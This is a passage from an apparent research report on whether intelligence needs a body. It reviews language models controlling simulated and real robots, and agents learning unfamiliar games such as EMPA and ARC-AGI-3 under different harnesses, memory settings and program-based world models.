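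Touch is therefore not strictly necessary for these tasks, because more demonstrations can take its place. A robot with force sensors might still need far fewer demonstrations or cope better with a stiff lock, but only a direct comparison could show whether it would.

RoboColiseum tests how well language models control robots in simulation. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports the results of withholding one kind of information at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of planning decisions more than doubled, from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.3. Without depth information, success also fell to 80%.

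Two other removals affected the system's self-model and its memory, not its senses. A human-written description of the gripper's shape and of how it touches objects served as the self-model. When this was removed, the model could try one hand position after another without finding a suitable one. In a task with blocks and a box, the full system succeeded with all four layouts, but with only two when it had no record of its earlier actions. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it, which a better hand would not have fixed.

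Joint readings may add little too, since the simulated walker in Keller and colleagues' curiosity experiments could do well from images alone.

### Language models that control robots

General language models learn mostly from text and images, so their performance can help show what a body is needed for. They should do badly at everything if thinking requires a body, but only at controlling one if that is the only ability that requires it.

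Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. They say the model had no training in simulated environments and no sensorimotor experience. At each step, the model received a new image and chose whether to drive forwards, drive backwards or turn, and by how much. The harness, which is the software that gives a language model memory, tools and a loop in which to act, kept all earlier images and reasoning available to the model.

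The robot had to find a toy penguin and touch it. Starting with its camera facing a wall, it succeeded in four out of five attempts. In one run, it drove 60 centimetres towards the penguin, which slipped out of view. The model inferred that the penguin was now to the robot's left, and the robot turned 25 degrees to find it. A little later, the robot lost the penguin again and set off towards a different one in the background. In the failed attempt, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it had no touch sensor to detect.

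Knocking the penguin over was harder. The robot managed it in two of five attempts, and in another it found the penguin but could not knock it over. In one successful run, the robot hit the penguin, backed away to see whether the penguin had fallen, and hit it again.

Spinelli and Martins conclude that the results challenge the view that a physical body is a prerequisite for this kind of intelligence. Ten trials with one model are little evidence, but one clear success is enough to refute the claim that a body is strictly necessary. The more serious limitation is that the task required little from the body. A few rough commands are enough to steer a two-wheeled robot across a floor, and it can correct a mistake by turning again.

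A humanoid is a much harder body to control. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

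Success varied widely by task. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and every model always walked to its goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes across ten tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. The models did best when the difficulty was working out what to do, and worst when it was handling awkward objects.

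Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. Ember-0 is a test of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

How well a language model can control a robot depends largely on how the two are connected. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple tools to orient themselves. Someone has already collected the body data used to train such a controller, and the language model decides what the controller should do. Google divided the factory work in much the same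 way.

Slowness is another limit. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the long delays between commands to the models' computing time and to internet speeds. A model this slow can fold a shirt, but it can't react in time to catch a falling cup. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, taking about 30 minutes and costing about $115 for each task completed.

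### Controlling a body and thinking without one

These results bear on two claims that are easy to confuse: that an agent needs data from bodies to control a body, and that it needs a body to think well in general.

The claim about control holds in practice for most of the robots here, although the data can take several forms and come from someone else's body. People steered the robots that learned to insert keys. Engineers supplied pretrained controllers and descriptions of grippers, and the humanoid's operators got five practice episodes per task. GPT-5.1 is an exception if it had no robot data, but only for a very simple body.

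The newest language models may not be exceptions. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, now ranks two of them above every dedicated robot model. These models control robots by writing code, and across 21 language models, coding skill largely predicts skill at robot control, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which gives it about nine times the predicted odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. Playground believes the developers trained their newest models specifically for robots, though its public results can't confirm this. If Playground is right, the recent jump in robot control is evidence that data from a body helps a model control one.

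A verbal hint can easily fix some failures that look like a lack of bodily experience. In RoboColiseum, a language model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it with both hands. The model's training text surely included the fact that pots have handles for lifting, so the model probably lacked the habit of applying that knowledge. Dedicated robot models may be better at this. In the same test, one of them beat all four language models at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, but the language models were better at following instructions and judging space.

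This evidence gives little support to the claim about thinking. The correlation between coding and robot control suggests that skills learned without a body carry over to controlling one, or that better models are better at both. It does not suggest that the bodies made the models better at coding. To test that, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without, and compare them on tasks that involve no body, such as programming or logic puzzles. The experiments by Hill and colleagues come closest to such a test, because they measure whether an agent can combine familiar words in new ways. Most of the advantage of the three-dimensional room in those experiments came from centring the picture.

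## Agents without bodies in games with unknown rules

Games with unexplained rules test whether an agent can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves, without also testing whether it can control a body. A language model that can't load a washing machine, for example, might still be able to work out what the buttons do. In these games, the agent acts by pressing a few keys and has to build a model of the world as it plays, often within a few hundred moves. The games bear on both parts of the question because the agent has no body and must decide for itself what to remember, try out and aim for.

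### A player that forms theories

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent (EMPA), which learned 90 simple video games. For comparison, 300 people played the same games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so neither the people nor the agent could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance.

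EMPA's world model is a description of the game in a small formal language. It specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. With ten kinds of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible descriptions. EMPA compares them with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a description, $s$ is what EMPA has seen and $a$ is what it has done. All descriptions start out equally probable. A collision has a probability of $1-\epsilon$ under a description that accounts for it, and $\epsilon$ under one that doesn't. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the player touches a yellow block, which vanishes. After this one contact, "the player picks up yellow blocks" is 99 times as probable as "yellow blocks stop the player".

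The most informative events are first contacts between kinds of object, so EMPA tries to bring together every pair of kinds it has not yet seen touch. With six kinds, there are 15 pairs. When the player picks something up, EMPA tries the contacts again, since a door may open only for a player who has a key.

EMPA plans how to reach its goals by simulating possible futures with the most probable description. To keep the search manageable, it gives higher scores to states that show partial progress, such as one fewer diamond left to collect, and to states in which the player is closer to the next diamond. It also discards simulated states that contain nothing new. After each real move, EMPA compares the result with its prediction, and it plans again if the player isn't in the predicted position or if a dangerous object nearby has moved unexpectedly.

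EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a model-free agent, was less than one-hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games.

Tsividis and colleagues then removed parts of EMPA. When random actions replaced curiosity, the agent failed badly in games where the player has to do something difficult, such as crossing a busy road, before the way to win becomes apparent. When any one of the three planning shortcuts was removed, the agent never completed a level in some games, and it performed even worse when several were removed. These reduced versions failed about as often as Double DQN, although they still had EMPA's method of learning a world model. So to do well in these games, the agent needed directed exploration and efficient planning as well as a good way to learn the model.

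The experiment shows what EMPA's design needs, and that design includes a lot of human knowledge. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it knew from the start which object it controlled and which were walls. It represented rules in the same formal language the games are written in, so the true rules were always among the possibilities. EMPA also saw the whole state of each game, so the experiment provides little evidence about memory. Tsividis and colleagues expect that agents with less built-in knowledge could perform as well.

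### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a newer set of games that gives the agent much less information. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that have no instructions, avoid language and outside knowledge, and rely only on basic notions such as that of an object. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) explains that the agent sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours, chooses an action and sees the next grid. Nobody tells it what the actions do or what the goal is. The levels of a game share their rules but differ in layout. In some games the player moves a piece around, while others are more like a drawing tool or a control panel and contain nothing that resembles a body.

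The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If $h$ is the number that a typical person needed for a level when playing for the first time, an agent that completes it in $a$ actions earns

$$\min\{115,\ 100\,(h/a)^2\}$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person to finish a level scores 25% on it. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If an agent plays the first two levels of a three-level game as efficiently as the person but never finishes the third, its score is $(1+2)/(1+2+3)$, or 50%.

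A low score can therefore mean slow play as well as failure. An agent that completed every level in three times the human number of actions would score only 11%. Exploration also lowers the score, because every exploratory action counts.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, modelling, setting goals, and planning and carrying out the plan. EMPA's name refers to all of these except setting goals.

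### From half a percent to a hundred

ARC Prize bases its official scores on a "semi-private" set of unpublished games. Its standard harness carries forward notes the language model selects. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

| Month in 2026 | Language model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
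|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

All but the last of the December scores come from results that ARC Prize released on December 4, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The last comes from a list kept by ARC Prize. That list doesn't name the harness, but it gives the adapter score for the other models. It also confirms the 100% for GPT-6.2.

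ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of two early models that scored below 0.5%. In Lehmann and colleagues' summary, the models typically failed because they correctly identified what an action did but drew the wrong general conclusion, mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished a level without learning anything they could use in the next. These failures had nothing to do with lacking a body.

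By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It had no separate world model, so it was building a world model in its reasoning.

### What the agent may remember

The adapter scores differ from the standard ones mainly because of what the language model can remember, an effect OpenAI had also found in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000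 characters, which hold about 42 grids at one character per cell.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It didn't report a score for each change alone, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence, since it used unpublished games and an outside organization ran it. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, the score was at least 98.4% at all these settings. More reasoning effort therefore partly made up for forgetting. Under the standard harness, it also lowered the total cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model solved the games in fewer actions.

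Neither comparison fully isolates memory, because the reasoning the adapter preserves also contains the model's rules for the game, its plans and its open questions. A language model that loses this reasoning loses its world model too, and has to rebuild it from notes. The standard harness also keeps some memory, so the test compares partial memory with fuller memory. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a strong model can do well with notes alone.

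### Rules written as a program

Several teams let the agent write its world model as a program. In Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and colleagues built, the program must have four functions. They set up a level's state from its first grid, update the state after an action, draw the grid that should result, and determine whether the level continues, ends in success or ends in failure. The harness replays the recorded moves through the program and compares the predicted grids with the real ones. A planner can then use the program to search for a sequence of actions that completes the level.

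The state can include things that no single grid shows. One game has a bar of 64 cells that shrinks as the player uses up a hidden budget of $M$ moves. After $n$ moves, the number of lit cells is

$$p_n = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{64\,(M-n)}{M}\right)$$

After one move, 63 cells are lit, which is consistent with any budget from 43 to 127. After the second, 61 are lit, which narrows the range to between 43 and 51. The true budget is 50. The program counts moves and so retains the information from past grids, much as a belief state does.

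Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of using such programs on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels. All four agents used Claude Opus 4.8 as their language model, had the same searchable record of past moves, and could run code.

| Who writes the program | Score | Levels completed | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07 | 157 | 6,110 |
| The player | 85.36 | 162 | 7,660 |
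| A separate builder, when the player asks | 88.49 | 166 | 6,510 |
| A separate builder, whenever a check fails | 83.07 | 162 | 9,020 |

Only the gap between the first and third rows is clearly larger than the variation from game to game, and each row is a single run. In the last row, automatic repair produced much more accurate programs, but the agent scored lower than when it could decide for itself when to ask for help. A program can reproduce every recorded move and still encode the wrong goal, which is another case of objective mismatch.

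Another harness, Schema, combines most of the functions in this report. It keeps a full record, writes the rules as a program, tests the program against the whole record and plans in it. It also tries actions that would tell rival programs apart, and cancels its plan when a prediction fails. Its often-quoted score of 98.98% on the public games combines results from two models, as Lehmann and colleagues point out. Schema first played every game with Opus 4.8, then replayed those that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5 and kept the better result for each, so a replay could only raise the score. There is also no score for the same models without Schema, so we can't tell what the program contributed.

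Lehmann and colleagues also describe a study by Rodionov that varied such parts one at a time. Agents that checked a program exactly against the record ranked first in all four matched settings but used the most resources. Only requiring the agent to write a program didn't always help.

Better language models have since made the program less important. When Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with four models from autumn 2026, every version, including the one without a program, averaged at least 98.68 on the public games. The GPT-6.2 models still needed fewer actions with a program. Automatic repair also saved actions for the Claude models, which don't build a program unprompted. GPT-6.2 Sol completed the set for about 31 dollars. Less than four months earlier, Opus 5 had needed 2,986 dollars.

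An agent that already has the rules may need little trial and error. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent the source code of its environments. It read the code and wrote policies that matched or beat those from conventional reinforcement learning, with much less experience. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the agent has to find the rules first.

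### Memory, supervision and checking

NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100%. AVO adds a persistent memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA deliberately left out a separate world-model layer like Tycho's, so a perfect score on these games doesn't require one.

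The size of the gain is harder to judge. The 30% matches ARC Prize's official 30.16% for Opus 5, so it probably comes from the semi-private games, while AVO played the public ones. That difference alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 13.3%. AVO also changed memory, tools and supervision together, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

A simpler system did almost as well. Strands Agents reached 99.95% by giving Opus 5 an external log of everything that had happened and letting it search the log with code. The agent wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. This design is based on PRO-LONG, which has no world-model component, but Lehmann and colleagues note that its agents sometimes wrote programs to predict the game and searched them for a solution. An agent can therefore perform a function without a component built for it, as the recurrent policy does when it remembers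 without a memory module.

Weaker language models seem to need more separate parts. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) removes memory, stored procedures and world models one at a time from a harness for smaller models. Every removal lowered success in every setting. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, success fell from 64.0% to 37.3% without world models, and by 17.3 points without procedures. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, removing memory lowered success the most, by 15.7 points. The most useful function therefore depends on the task as well as the language model.

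The evidence on self-monitoring is weaker. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studies a smaller model that could state the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game but skipped the test that would have confirmed them. Making such a model check more doesn't always help it complete more levels. Checks use computation, written descriptions fill the context window, and exploratory actions lower the score. EMPA avoided much of this overhead because it compared its predictions with the results of moves it was making anyway.

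### Knowledge borrowed from people with bodies

Language models have no bodies, but people with bodies wrote most of the text they learn from, and that text is full of keys that open doors and walls that stop people. EMPA's developers likewise built pushing and picking up into its formal language. These agents may learn games quickly only because they start with some of the knowledge that people gained through their bodies.

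The design of the games partly addresses this objection. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out familiar facts, so the training text doesn't state the rules of a new game. But the design can't remove an agent's general ideas of objects, obstacles and containers, which make some rules much more plausible than others. An agent saves many actions if it tests whether walls block movement before it tries stranger rules.

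MuZero mastered Go and chess without text or a body, so an agent can learn a world model of a game without borrowed knowledge. But MuZero trained on an enormous number of games, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 has a few hundred moves. Borrowed knowledge may well be necessary in practice for learning that fast. The objection therefore shows that experience gathered by bodies may be valuable data, but not that the agent needs a body of its own. The robots that learned from other people's steering support the same conclusion.

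Games whose rules contradict bodily experience would make a better test. In one such game, objects might pass through walls but not through empty space. If agents rely heavily on what people know from having bodies, they should need many more moves in it than in a game with ordinary walls, and more than their general skill would predict. A language model trained only on code and mathematics would also test this idea, because it would lack much of that knowledge.

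### Flat games that wait

The games are also much simpler than a kitchen. In these games, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so EMPA could learn a rule from one contact and Tycho could require an exact match. In a kitchen, a cup sometimes slips, so a program that had to reproduce every grasp exactly would keep failing its checks even if its rules were basically right.

ARC-AGI-3 also pauses while the agent computes its next action. *AutoPILOT* (2026) measures the effect of such pauses on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. Under a harness called VISTA, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 84.1% of the tasks when the games paused and 42.9% when they ran in real time. In AutoPILOT's own harness, the language model writes small controllers that act without waiting for its next decision, and success fell only from 82.9% to 80.0% in real time. The loss from real-time play therefore depends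 partly on how the agent acts. Like Dreamer, AutoPILOT's harness does the slow computation beforehand and leaves moment-to-moment choices to a fast policy.

These limits matter more for what the results imply about robots than for the claim that thinking in general needs a body, since plenty of demanding work also proceeds in discrete steps and allows time to think. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team sees the same mix of goal-finding, planning, memory and exploration behind AI's 2026 proofs concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis.

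### Who built the harness

A score obtained with a harness may partly measure how well the harness's designers understand the games. The consultancy Noqta reports that in ARC Prize's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness tuned to particular games. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defends its standard harness on similar grounds, arguing that a comparison is fair only without settings specific to one provider.

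Agents are especially easy to tune to the 25 public games, which have been online since March. Lehmann and colleagues developed Tycho on five of them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes scores on the public games as self-reported and unverified. The 100% scores of Tycho and AVO are therefore weaker evidence than Astra's 99.9% on unpublished games.

Some harnesses, however, contain no knowledge of the games. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning adds no knowledge of any particular game, yet it was enough to lift Astra above 98%. Game-specific help can even do harm. According to ARC Prize's account of a competition for open-source agents, the leading team, Tufa Labs, found that its handmade tools hurt its language model, which did better when it improvised. Another team's best run used none of its extra machinery. Tufa Labs later won the final round with 72.56%.

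Improvements in language models have already removed most of the benefit of designed world models on the public games, but not yet that of designed memory. GPT-6.2 Astra still scores about 30 points lower when the harness discards its reasoning, and a person has to decide that the harness should keep it.
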